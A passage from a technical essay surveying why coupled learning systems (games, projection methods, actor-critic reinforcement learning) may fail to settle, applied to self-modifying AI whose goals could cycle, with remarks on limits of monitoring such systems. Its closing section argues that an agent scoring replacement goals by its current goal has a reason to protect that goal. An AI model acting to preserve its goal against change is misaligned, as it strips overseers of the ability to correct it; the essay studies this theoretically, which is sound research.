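Real scores will often fall somewhere between identical and independent. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, let the second part's score in each state equal the first part's with probability p, and otherwise draw it independently. As the number of options grows, the chance that best responses lead to a stable state goes to one for any p above zero, but to zero if p is exactly zero. Even a 1% overlap therefore makes reaching a stable state nearly certain if there are enough options, though presumably it takes a very large number.

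*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) covers scores that almost fit a shared measure. The parts then end up among approximate equilibria, states where no part can gain much by changing alone. How much a part could still gain depends on how far the scores are from an exact fit.

Engineers often build systems in which each part interacts with only a few others, and this can also make settling less likely. *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* finds that if the scores are random and each part's score depends on only a limited number of other parts, the chance that any stable state exists shrinks exponentially as the system grows. If no stable state exists, the parts can't settle, whatever order they move in.

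### When the parts' demands are incompatible

In the earlier example, alternating projections between two crossing lines led to their shared point. Periodic projection extends this to any number of parts, which take turns moving one shared state in a fixed order. Each part has a convex set of acceptable points, meaning that any point on the straight line between two acceptable points is also acceptable. The sets need not have a point in common, so the model also covers cases where no state satisfies every part.

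Suppose two people share a thermostat. One accepts any temperature up to 18 degrees, the other accepts any temperature of 21 degrees or more, and each changes the setting as little as possible. The setting goes back and forth between 18 and 21 forever.

The two parts never agree, but this loop brings them as close as their demands allow, because 18 and 21 are the closest pair of acceptable temperatures. Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, trace the general result to Cheney and Goldstein, who proved in 1959 that a loop between two convex sets always joins two points that are as close together as possible.

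Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that three or more parts also approach a loop that visits each set in turn, if at least one of the sets is bounded. The natural guess is that this loop also minimises some quantity, such as its total length.

A triangle with sides of length 1 shows that this guess is wrong. Suppose there are three parts, and each accepts only the points on one side. If the state is on the first side at a distance s from the corner ahead, the next part moves it to the nearest point on the second side, which is s/2 beyond that corner and 1 − s/2 from the following one. The distance to the corner ahead stays the same from side to side only if s = 1 − s/2, which gives s = 2/3. Any deviation from 2/3 halves with each move, so the state settles into a loop that touches each side 2/3 from the corner ahead. This loop has length √3 (about 1.73), while a loop through the midpoints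 of the sides would have length 1.5. If the parts move in the reverse order, the state settles into the mirror image of the first loop, even though the parts' demands are the same.

### No common objective behind the loops

Mathematicians wondered for decades whether some function other than the total length would work. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that for three or more parts in a space of at least two dimensions, there is no function Φ of the parts' points whose minimisers are the loops for every choice of convex sets.

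To prove this, call the parts A, B and C, in the order they move, and suppose that Φ exists. Let A accept only the centre of the plane and C accept only some other point. B moves right after A, so B's point in the loop is the point nearest the centre in B's acceptable set. Φ must pick out this point whatever that set is, so Φ can depend on B's point only through its distance from the centre, except at certain distances that the rest of the proof can avoid.

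Now let C accept every point on a short line segment centred on A's point, with a left end L and a right end R. Let B accept a single point on the same line. This is either r, some way beyond R, or l, equally far out on the left. C moves right after B, so C's point in the loop is R if B is at r, and L if B is at l. Keep A at the centre and write Φ(B's point, C's point). Then

Φ(r, R) < Φ(r, L) = Φ(l, L) < Φ(l, R) = Φ(r, R)

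The inequalities hold because each loop has to be the only minimiser for its sets, and the equalities hold because r and l are equally far from the centre. Together they imply that Φ(r, R) is smaller than itself, which is impossible.

Two parts behave differently from three because of which part responds to which. *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* (2020) describes the loops as Nash equilibria, in which each part's point is the one in its own set closest to the point of the part that moved before it. Two parts respond to each other equally, as the test for a strict potential requires, and their shared measure is the squared distance between their points. With three parts, B responds to A, but A responds only to C, so influence runs one way around the circle and the test fails.

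The theorem rules out a single measure, fixed in advance, that would give the right loops when minimised, whatever the parts' demands were. For any one choice of sets, we can still invent a function that the loop minimises, such as the distance from that loop. But this explains nothing, because we have to know the loop before we can write down the function.

So a system whose parts have settled into a steady routine need not have a goal that the routine serves. In the triangle system, each part makes only the smallest change that satisfies its own demand, and the pattern depends on both those demands and the order of turns. Someone who watched the system for long enough could predict its every move, and might reasonably look for an objective behind the pattern, even though there isn't one.

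### Getting a compromise instead

A random order doesn't make the state settle here, because no point is acceptable to every part. *Random Function Iterations for Stochastic Fixed Point Problems* (2020) studies repeated projection onto randomly selected flat sets, such as lines and planes. The state keeps moving, but under suitable conditions the probabilities of finding it in different places settle.

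A better remedy is to change what the parts respond to. Baillon and colleagues describe a procedure in which all the parts move at once, each to its acceptable point nearest the average of the other parts' points. Every part now responds equally to every other, so the parts again share a measure, which is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs. The procedure converges to points that minimise this sum, provided at least one part's set of acceptable points is bounded. On the triangle, the parts settle at the three midpoints.

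Shorter steps can also help. If each part on the triangle moves the state only a tenth of the way to its side, the loop shrinks from a length of 1.73 to about 0.09 and stays close to the centre. The centre minimises the sum of the squared distances to the three sides, so it is a reasonable compromise. Censor and Zaknoon report a 1983 proof for systems of linear equations, where each part's set is flat. It shows that as the steps shrink towards zero, the loops close in on a point that minimises a sum of squared distances.

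A. R. De Pierro conjectured that the same would be true of convex sets in general. *Asymptotic behavior of compositions of under-relaxed nonexpansive operators* (2013) listed the question as open, but *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (2018) constructed sets for which the conjecture is false. Such a compromise point exists for those sets, but the loops don't converge to it as the steps get shorter.

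## Proofs that no update rule settles in every case

The failures described so far belong to particular update rules, such as exact best responses, simultaneous gradient steps or a fixed order of turns. Changing the rule often prevented them, and game theorists spent decades looking for a rule that always settles. The first negative results covered a single rule. Together, the results now cover nearly all rules, though each has exceptions.

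In most of these results, a part can choose at random, for example by picking each of three options a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that when such choices are allowed, every game with finitely many options has at least one equilibrium, so the question is whether the parts can reach one.

### Learning from the whole record

In fictitious play, each part chooses its best response to the other's entire record of past choices. A single new choice hardly changes a long record, so this should reduce the kind of flipping that shorter steps stopped in the two-number example. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average choices converge to an equilibrium when two parts have exactly opposed scores. Some game theorists conjectured that this would happen in every game.

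In 1964 Shapley found a counterexample with two parts and three options each. Put the options A, B and C in a circle. Part 1 scores 1 if it matches part 2, and part 2 scores 1 if it is one step ahead of part 1. Every other result scores 0. In the only equilibrium, both parts choose each option a third of the time. Fictitious play instead goes round six states:

(A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, C) → (C, C) → (C, A) → (A, A)

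The record delays each switch but doesn't prevent it. At (A, A), part 2 moves on to B once part 1's record has more As than Cs, which takes longer as the record grows. Shapley's formulas imply that each run of identical choices is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous lap. By the time a run ends, it therefore makes up about 32% of the history, which is enough to keep each option's share of a part's past choices swinging between about 13% and 59% forever.

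Shapley's proof of the cycle covers a whole class of scores, and with small changes it also works when the parts take turns. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove more generally that, for any number of parts, a cycle is stable under fictitious play if no part can improve its score by stepping off it. Such a cycle is also stable under the replicator dynamic, a smooth rule that gradually makes the better-scoring options more likely.

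Shapley suspected that fictitious play fails to converge only in games that mix coordination with competition. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes his game as a combination of one in which both parts have the same score and one in which their scores are opposed. Fictitious play converges in both kinds of game, so the cycle comes from the mixture. This is discouraging for designed systems, whose parts usually agree about some things and conflict over others.

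### Rules that ignore the other parts' scores

In fictitious play, best responses and ordinary gradient steps, each part updates using its own score and what the others are doing, but not the others' scores. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. They prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule always converges to equilibrium, even if it is only applied to games with exactly one. Their proof doesn't assume that the parts try to improve their scores.

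One of their proofs uses a game by the economist James Jordan. Three parts sit in a circle and have two options each, and each part scores by differing from the next. At the only equilibrium, every part picks its first option with probability ½. The proof goes like this:

- Raise one of part 3's rewards by 10%. The equilibrium shifts so that part 1's probability is 0.524 and the others stay at ½.
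- A rule that finds this new equilibrium must leave part 1 at rest there.
- Part 1's own score hasn't changed, and its rule can't use part 3's score. So part 1 must also rest at 0.524 in the original game, where it ought to be moving back to ½.
- The same goes for every value close to ½, and for every part. Near the equilibrium, no part corrects its own displacement.

Here, the kind of matrix of rates used for GANs has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero in this case, so they can't all have negative real parts, as steady convergence would require.

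Several rules make the Dirac-GAN, the two-parameter GAN from earlier, converge. This is consistent with the proofs because its parts have opposed scores, so each part's score determines the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell list games with opposed scores and two-part potential games among the special families where uncoupled rules can succeed. Outside these families, a designer who controls the whole system can let each part use the others' scores, as consensus optimisation does, but teams training separate parts can't do this without sharing their objectives.

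Randomness is another way around these proofs. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) give a rule that uses only the last two rounds. A part repeats its choice if no part changed its choice between those rounds and its own choice is a best response to the others. Otherwise it picks an option at random. If there is an equilibrium in which no part chooses at random, the parts are certain to settle at one. Remembering only one round isn't enough in general.

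The rule is little more than a random search that stops when no part has a reason to change. With three parts, ten options each and one such equilibrium, all the parts must hit the right combination twice in a row by luck, which takes about a million rounds on average. With ten parts, it takes about 10²⁰ rounds. If one of the parts were a goal, the system would try out goals at random throughout the search.

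### What chain recurrence adds

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) drop the restriction on information. Their theorem covers every deterministic rule under which the next state depends continuously on the current one. To state it, they need a definition of where a system ends up that also works when its motion is complicated or chaotic.

Milionis and colleagues use chain recurrence, which the mathematician Charles Conley developed in the 1970s. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it when we allow errors along the way, however small we require them to be. They compare this to an adversary who manipulates the round-off errors in a computation to convince us that we are on a cycle. Fixed points and ordinary cycles are chain recurrent, but so are some states that would never recur without errors.

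In the example with two numbers, if ab = 0.5, the only chain recurrent state is x = y = 0. Errors of size e in y can't keep y more than 2e away from 0, so no other state recurs once e is small enough. If ab = 1, every state on the line of fixed points is chain recurrent, and small errors can carry the system from any of them to any other, which is why ab = 1 was a borderline case of drift.

Conley proved that every such system has a function that decreases along the system's path except at chain recurrent states, and is constant on each connected group of those states. So if a rule reliably leads to equilibria, its chain recurrent states should be exactly the equilibria.

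### A game with a ring of equilibria

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens described a game for which no rule can do this. It has two parts with three options each, and its equilibria form a ring in the four-dimensional space of the parts' probabilities.

Suppose a rule keeps every equilibrium still, and some measure falls steadily everywhere else until the system reaches the ring of equilibria. A sheet can be stretched across the ring, like a soap film on a wire loop. Applying the rule to every point of the sheet leaves its edge in place, because the edge consists of equilibria. After enough time, the whole sheet must lie inside a thin tube around the ring. But the tube has a hole in the middle, so no unbroken sheet inside it can span the ring. The sheet would have to tear, which is impossible under a continuous rule.

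This theorem is easy to overstate. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), the later version of the paper, Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a flat disk whose edge consists of equilibria. Every state inside the disk moves straight up and slows down as it nears the edge, so every start leads to an equilibrium. But a tiny error can push a state at the bottom of the disk into the interior, and it then crosses to the top. More tiny errors can move it around the edge to the bottom again. The whole disk is therefore chain recurrent, and no measure of progress exists.

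So the theorem means that in the game with the ring, any rule that leaves every equilibrium unchanged also has other states to which the system can keep returning, however small the errors. It doesn't imply that some starts must miss the equilibria when there are no errors. The failure with errors is probably more relevant to a system that modifies itself through noisy tests.

Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and call a state an approximate equilibrium if no part can gain more than ε by changing alone. Milionis and colleagues calculate that these states still form a ring for ε up to about 0.09, and that the hole in the ring closes between 0.09 and 0.12. The same argument applies as long as the hole remains. The thicker ring also survives small changes to the scores, so the result for approximate equilibria holds for games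 with slightly different scores too.

That version assumes that the rule keeps every approximate equilibrium still. The assumption seems reasonable for a system whose acceptance test ignores small gains.

### Why a rule may exist and still be useless

A ring of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences in the scores. Nearly all games are non-degenerate, which means they have no such coincidences and their equilibria are isolated points. Milionis and colleagues point out that a convergent rule exists for these games, one that moves straight towards a single chosen equilibrium from every starting point. However, writing that rule requires finding an equilibrium first.

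No efficient method is known for finding an equilibrium. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, so an efficient method would show that P = PPAD, which most computer scientists doubt. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask whether a convergent rule can at least have steps that are easy to compute, even if it takes an enormous number of them.

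They show that even a single step is hard to compute for the rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium. The step's direction determines a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If the step could be computed efficiently, an equilibrium could be found efficiently too.

An update rule may come with a measure of progress, a number that improves at every step until the system reaches equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute in every game, two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different would be the same. So even if someone finds an efficient convergent rule, a monitor probably can't verify its progress with an efficient measure that works in every game.

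No one yet knows whether an efficient convergent rule could exist without such a measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule would imply P = PPAD. They also show that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to resolve the question.

### When there is nowhere good to stop

In the games so far, an equilibrium always exists because the parts can choose at random. A trained network usually has one definite set of weights, so there may be no equilibrium. Letcher uses this to prove a result that holds even for update rules that use randomness or memory. The result applies directly to self-modifying systems because he explicitly counts components of a single system as players.

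The simpler of his two main examples can be worked out by hand. Part x lowers the loss L₁ and part y lowers L₂, where

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L₂ = −L₁

If both parts follow their gradients in infinitely short steps, they move at these rates:

dx/dt = x − y − x³

dy/dt = x + y − y³

The only state where both rates are zero is (0, 0). There each part is at a peak of its own loss and would benefit from any small change it made alone, in either direction. The squared distance from (0, 0) changes at the rate

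2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴)

This is positive when the distance is between 0 and 1, and negative when it is more than about 1.41. So from any other start, the state ends up in the band between 1 and about 1.41, and it keeps moving because the band has no resting place.

Letcher proves that the extragradient method, the optimistic method, consensus optimisation and several others also almost surely fail to settle here if their settings are small enough. Most of these methods work on the Dirac-GAN because the state there circles the centre without being pushed inward or outward, so a little damping is enough. Here the centre pushes the state away, and although a strong enough correction could hold the state at the centre, that is the worst place for it to stop.

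In this example one part's loss can fall without limit if the other's rises. In Letcher's stronger example this can't happen, because both losses grow without limit as the state moves far away in any direction. A single loss of that kind always has a minimum, but here the only critical point is again a peak for both parts. This is the two-part system mentioned earlier, in which every rule ends in one of four ways: both losses grow without limit, the state rests at the peak, it halts where a part could still improve, or it cycles.

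The first three are plainly bad. Cycling may be the lesser evil, in Letcher's words, but the system behaves inconsistently while it cycles, and whoever stops the process has to stop it at a state that some part would still change. In 1,000 runs of each method with small settings, every run cycled.

It follows that under any rule that avoids the first three outcomes and computes each state from the last, this system has no measure of progress, meaning a continuous quantity that falls with every move. Such a rule keeps bringing the state back close to places where it is still moving, and at each return the measure would have to rise back to a value it had already passed. A better monitor therefore couldn't supply one.

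Giving the system one good resting place doesn't help much either. Letcher alters the example so that its only critical point is a proper minimum for both parts, but the system reaches it only from a limited region of starting points. For any given way of choosing the start, he can make that region so small that the system almost always misses the minimum. A designer could therefore check that the intended goal is stable against small disturbances and still have a system that almost never reaches it.

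### When the averages settle but the goal doesn't

One reply to these results is that the parts' choices needn't settle as long as their average choices do. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it scores at least as well as it would have by sticking to its best single option. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) explains that when two parts with opposed scores both learn this way, their average choices approach an equilibrium, although their current choices often don't.

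This can take a long time. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error in fictitious play after t steps shrinks like 1/√t, so that halving it takes four times as many steps. Daskalakis and Pan showed that with n options and unlucky tie-breaking, the error can shrink as slowly as t to the power −1/n. With ten options, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

When scores aren't opposed, the averages may not settle, as in Shapley's game. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that in two-part games with an equilibrium that uses every option, averages converge on stable cycles of four states but not on longer ones. Good averages also don't guarantee good choices. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), learning can be optimal by the standards for uncoupled rules and still consist entirely of options that are worse than some alternative whatever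 the other parts do.

The reply is much weaker when a goal cycles, because an agent acts on its current goal. Suppose the goal of an agent managing a forest alternates between preserving the trees and selling the timber. Its average goal may be a sensible compromise, but the agent never acts on it, and the trees are gone after the first period of selling. Averages are a good guide only if actions under one goal can offset actions under another, as when a shop keeps slightly too much stock one week and slightly too little the next.

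A designer could instead make the agent act on the running average of its past goals. This would work if the average converged and the average of two goals were itself a meaningful goal, but neither is guaranteed. In Shapley's game, the average never converges. Averaging the weights of two neural-network evaluators may not produce one whose judgements lie between theirs.

Shapley's growing runs are also a problem for monitoring. If a system's goals cycled this way, it would keep the same goal for longer and longer periods, and each period would look like better evidence that the goal had settled. A goal could stay the same for 10,000 rounds and then change.

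### Accepting the cycle as the answer

Some game theorists argue that when learning leads to a cycle, the cycle describes the game's outcome better than an equilibrium that nobody reaches. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes chain recurrent states as the solution of a game, and *α-Rank* uses a related idea to rank agents. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an efficient test of whether a given cycle is stable, so at least some cycles are predictable.

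A cycle can also score better than the equilibrium. In Shapley's game, exactly one part scores 1 at each of the six states, so the total is always 1. At the equilibrium, the parts sometimes reach combinations where neither scores, so the average total is ⅔. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found a version of Jordan's game in which the cycle's advantage can be arbitrarily large.

As a prediction, this seems right. If the process is going to cycle, it's more useful to know which states it will visit than to study an equilibrium it won't reach. But comparing scores assumes that the scoring stays the same while the parts change. If the goal itself changes, the agent may rate the same outcome differently at each stage of the cycle, so judging what is better requires a standard from outside the cycle. A designer could still accept a cycle of goals, but a good average wouldn't be enough. Every goal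 in the cycle would have to be acceptable, even the worst, and so would anything the agent might do while changing from one goal to the next.

### Are the counterexamples typical?

The third reply is that real systems may not look like these constructions. Letcher himself says that cycles may not arise in the large systems people care about, and he leaves the question open even for GANs. The ring of equilibria is a rare coincidence. In random games with three or more parts, a random order of turns nearly always leads to a stable state if there is one. Johnston and colleagues prove that a simple adaptive rule reaches a stable state in all but a vanishing share of the large games that have one.

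Milionis and colleagues, however, cite numerical studies that suggest chaos is typical for some learning rules in complicated games. Even if failures to settle are rare, they can persist when a game changes slightly. Shapley's cycle survives small changes to the scores, and Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem needs only an arbitrarily small range of games around Jordan's. A designer who happened to build such a system therefore couldn't expect small imperfections to make it settle.

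Still, this reply is the most useful of the three for goals, because it doesn't require accepting a goal that keeps moving. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every system, but allow guarantees for particular kinds, such as systems whose parts share a measure. Anyone who wants a goal to settle therefore can't rely on the update rule alone, and has to establish something about how the system's parts score each other.

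## A policy and its critic improved in turn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers understand fairly well how two of its parts, the policy and the critic, relate to each other. The policy chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the policy will collect. The critic's score is its accuracy, and the policy's score comes from the critic's estimates. The two parts don't compete, and neither can change the rules of the environment that provides the rewards.

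### Why the exact version stops

In each state of the environment, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by αᵗ. The discount factor α lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Policy iteration alternates between two steps. The critic computes the value of every state under the current policy. The policy then picks, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and α times the critic's value for the next state. If the current action ties for best, the policy keeps it.

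Suppose the agent follows the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. From every state, this is at least as good as following the old policy throughout, because the new actions were the best ones on that assumption. For the same reason, following the new policy for a second step is no worse, wherever the first step leads. The same argument applies to every later step, so following the new policy forever is at least as good as following the old one from every state, and if any action changed, it is better from at least one.

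The process therefore never returns to an earlier policy. The number of policies is finite (59,049 with 10 states and 3 actions in each), so the process must stop. Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, adds that it stops at an optimal policy. If no one-step change helps in any state, the same argument shows that a longer series of changes doesn't help either.

An exact critic's state depends only on the policy, so the policy and critic together behave like a single part that improves a single measure, such as the sum of all the values.

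### When states have to share an estimate

Most interesting problems have too many states for the critic to store a value for each. It has to estimate values using a limited number of parameters, so training it on some states also changes its estimates for others.

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show what can go wrong even with only two policies. The agent makes one choice, at the start, to go left or right. The left path leads through state B and then D, and the right path through C and then E. There is no discounting. B is worth 0 and C is worth 2, so going right is better. But the critic must assign the same value to B and E, and the same value to C and D.

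Young and Sutton give three versions, which differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path:

| Value of D | Value of E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 and 1, so right looks better | 3 and 2, so left looks better | switches every round |
| −1 | −1 | 0 and −1, so left looks better | −1 and 2, so right looks better | keeps whichever policy it has |
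| −1 | 3 | 0 and −1, so left looks better | 3 and 2, so left looks better | settles on left, the worse policy |

In the top row, an agent that goes left sees only B, worth 0, and D, worth 1. The critic learns both values exactly, but it also values C at 1, because C shares D's number. So the policy switches to the right, where the agent sees C, worth 2, and E, worth 3. The critic now values B at 3, so the policy switches back.

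In all three versions, the critic's estimates are correct for every state on the path the agent takes, so the critic would score perfectly in every round on a test based on the agent's own experience. Its errors are all in its estimates for the other path, and the policy needs those estimates to compare the two paths. Young and Sutton find the same problems in a wide range of algorithms, including some that use neural networks.

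### What rules out oscillation

*Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) divides the critic's possible settings into regions, one for each policy. A policy's region contains the settings that make that policy look best. A policy is stable if training the critic on it produces settings in its own region. Otherwise the process moves to another policy. Each policy has exactly one successor and there are finitely many policies, so the process ends either at a stable policy or in a loop, but it is hard to predict which. In a two-state example, the process loops, but when Bertsekas changes the sign of a single cost, there are two stable policies instead.

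He also proves that the policies can't oscillate if the critic's method of approximation is the same for every policy and is monotone, meaning that higher inputs never lower any of its estimates. The critic then rates each new policy at least as highly as the last, and the argument from the exact version applies. Averaging over groups of states meets both conditions if the weights in the averages stay fixed. The critic in Young and Sutton's example also averages over groups, but its weights change with the policy because they depend on how often the current policy visits each state.

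Suppose the critic in the top row gave weight w to the states on the right path and 1 − w to those on the left, whatever the policy did. B's estimated value would then be 3w and C's would be 1 + w. The policy would settle after one turn, on the right if w were less than ½ and on the left if it were more. Fixed weights stop the oscillation, but they also determine which policy results, and it can easily be the worse one.

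### How much oscillation can cost

Bertsekas compares two bounds on how far the policies can fall short of the best one. Let δ be the critic's largest error in any state. In the long run, the shortfall is at most

2αδ/(1 − α)² if the policies oscillate, and

2αδ/(1 − α) if they settle.

The second bound is easier to derive. The critic can overrate the chosen next state by up to δ and underrate the alternative by up to δ. The discount multiplies both errors by α, so a single choice can lose at most 2αδ. The same loss, discounted, can recur at every later step, so the total loss is at most 2αδ(1 + α + α² + …), or 2αδ/(1 − α).

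At a discount of 0.9, this comes to 18δ. If the policy keeps changing, each round shrinks the existing shortfall to at most 0.9 times its size but can add as much as 18δ. The two effects balance at a shortfall of 180δ, which is the first bound. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the critic is never wrong by more than 0.1. A settled policy then falls short by at most 1.8. For a policy that keeps changing, the bound is 18, which is no guarantee because no policy can fall short by more than 10 with these rewards.

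Bertsekas says that the weaker bound is tight in theory but usually too pessimistic in practice. The stronger bound doesn't guarantee that a settled policy is good, because δ includes errors in states the agent never visits. In the bottom row of the table, the critic's final estimates for C and E are both off by 3.

Bertsekas cites Tetris as evidence that oscillation does real harm. Policy iteration with a standard set of 22 features averaged a few thousand points, while a random search over weights for the same features scored between 600,000 and 900,000.

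### Oscillation as overshooting

Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* explains the oscillation differently. It considers policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that can change gradually. For a common class of these policies, it shows that switching outright to the best-looking action is equivalent to taking an infinitely long gradient step. The policy oscillates when the gradient points towards a mixture of actions and the step overshoots that mixture.

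In the top row of the table, if the agent goes right with probability ρ, B looks worth 3ρ and C looks worth 1 + ρ, so going right looks better when ρ is below ½ and going left looks better when it is above ½. Shorter steps make the policy settle at ½, much as they stopped the flipping in the two-number example. But it then earns an average of 1, no more than it earned while oscillating and half of what it would earn by always going right.

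The critic can also settle while the policy keeps switching, which *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls chattering. This can happen when the critic updates only partly on each turn. In this example, both estimates could approach 1.5, where even a tiny fluctuation can change which path looks better.

Wagner also tested whether oscillation caused the drop in Tetris scores, as researchers had suggested. A policy that kept some randomness in its choices avoided the drop, and the oscillations that did appear were mostly temporary. However, the equations for the critic became so unstable that small errors in the data could often grow more than a billionfold. Wagner concludes that this instability, perhaps together with too little exploration, probably explains the low scores. This seems more convincing than Bertsekas's suggestion, which rested on the pattern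 of scores, so the Tetris results are weak evidence that oscillation does much damage in practice.

### A critic that learns much faster

Actor-critic methods use the gradual kind of policy, called the actor. After each step in the environment, the critic adjusts its estimates and the actor moves slightly along the gradient those estimates imply. The critic is always slightly out of date because the policy it evaluates keeps changing.

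One solution is to make the critic learn much faster than the actor. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analyses pairs of noisy updates in which one becomes ever slower relative to the other. For example, the critic's step size could be 1/k⁰·⁶ after k steps, and the actor's 1/k. The critic's steps are then about 16 times as long as the actor's after 1,000 steps, and about 250 times after a million. The actor hardly moves while the critic learns, so each actor update uses a critic that has effectively settled.

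Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, use this separation to prove a convergence result. Their main assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the policy's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters.
- Under every available policy, the agent can get from any state to any other, without being locked into a fixed rhythm.
- The critic's features cover every direction in which the actor can change the policy, and none of the features is redundant.
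- Both step sizes shrink, slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares don't, and the ratio of the actor's step to the critic's goes to zero.

With one type of critic, the gradient of the policy's true performance then comes arbitrarily close to zero repeatedly, with probability one. If the actor's parameters stay bounded, the gradient converges to zero. For critics that reduce noise by introducing some bias, the gradient is guaranteed only to become small repeatedly. Konda and Tsitsiklis don't guarantee that the method finds the best policy, and the parameters may never settle even if the gradient converges to zero.

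A critic that meets the condition on features can still be wrong about a great deal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that its remaining error is at right angles to the gradient, so it doesn't bias the actor. In Young and Sutton's example, the actor can change only how often it goes right. Using the total rewards, a critic with a feature for that choice would learn that going right earns 2 more, as long as the policy still tried both paths.

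Unequal learning rates work here because every policy has one correct critic, which changes smoothly with the policy. They didn't help in the Dirac-GAN because there is usually no best discriminator for the fast part to reach. The fast critic also needs fixed rewards to learn from. If its target could change, it would quickly settle on whatever the target had become.

These guarantees describe the limit of endless training. For finite training times, *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that the actor enters a chosen safe region by a certain step and stays there.

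The actor can also update faster than the critic. The policy then always fits the critic's current estimates, while the critic slowly moves towards the values those choices would produce. This imitates value iteration, another standard method, whose exact version reduces the largest error to at most α times its previous size in every round. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) proves that the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε with this arrangement grows like 1/ε², a rate previously achieved only by methods whose actor and critic update at similar speeds. An evaluator that developers freeze for a period is also the slower of the two parts.

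### When the speeds are alike

In practice, the actor and critic usually learn at similar speeds. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, call separating the two speeds an artificial device that makes proofs easier but wastes samples. Without that separation, the critic's errors can misdirect the actor, and changes in the actor's policy can make the critic less accurate, so neither is guaranteed to improve steadily.

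Let G be the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward, E the critic's error, and s the steepness of the performance gradient. Let η be the actor's step size and rη the critic's. Leaving out noise, the inequalities that Kumar and colleagues derive have this form, with positive constants c₁ to c₄:

change in G ≤ η(−c₁s² + c₂sE)

change in E² ≤ η(−c₃rE² + c₄sE)

The c₂ term is the harm a mistaken critic does to the policy, and the c₄ term is the harm a moving policy does to the critic. Either can outweigh the improvement in its own line. But if we add the lines, the improvements outweigh both kinds of harm whenever

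4c₁c₃r > (c₂ + c₄)²

So the critic only needs to be faster by a large enough fixed factor, whereas Konda and Tsitsiklis's ratio of speeds grows without limit. The sum G + E² then measures the pair's progress, although neither part uses it as a score. Noise adds terms proportional to η², which stay under control if the steps shrink.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero, so the policy approaches the best possible one. Halving the bound on the shortfall takes 8 times as many samples, compared with 16 times in earlier work. Halving the bound on the critic's error takes 64 times as many. These results assume that the agent keeps exploring and that the policy and the critic each have a separate number for every action in every state. So they don't cover critics that share estimates between states, and that sharing caused the trouble in Young and Sutton's example.

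Two other recent papers cover problems with continuous states. *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (2025) studies a standard control problem in which a cost estimate, a critic and an actor all update at proportional speeds. *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (2025) studies updates with infinitely short steps and describes the critic's learning as damping and the policy's changes as a force that works against it. The paper shows that neither part can become infinite in a finite time. To show that the policy stays within fixed bounds forever, it also requires a discount factor small enough that the agent doesn't look too far ahead.

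Similar speeds can still lead to cycling. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor and critic as players with different scores, and its simple examples include cycling under ordinary gradient steps. Its remedy is to make one part the leader, with a gradient that includes how the leader's own step will change the other part's response. The other part therefore doesn't have to catch up before the leader moves. This reduced the cycling in the examples, and on a set of standard simulated tasks it did at least as well as the ordinary methods and often much better. The proof of convergence applies only when training starts close enough to an equilibrium.

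## When the goal is one of the parts that can be changed

The environment's rewards stayed fixed while the policy and its critic adjusted to each other. An agent that can rewrite its own code may also be able to change what it counts as a reward. Its goal is then another part it can change, and it needs a standard for scoring any proposed replacement. If it uses its current goal as that standard, almost every other goal scores worse, so the agent has a reason to keep the goal it has.

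### Why a goal tends to protect itself

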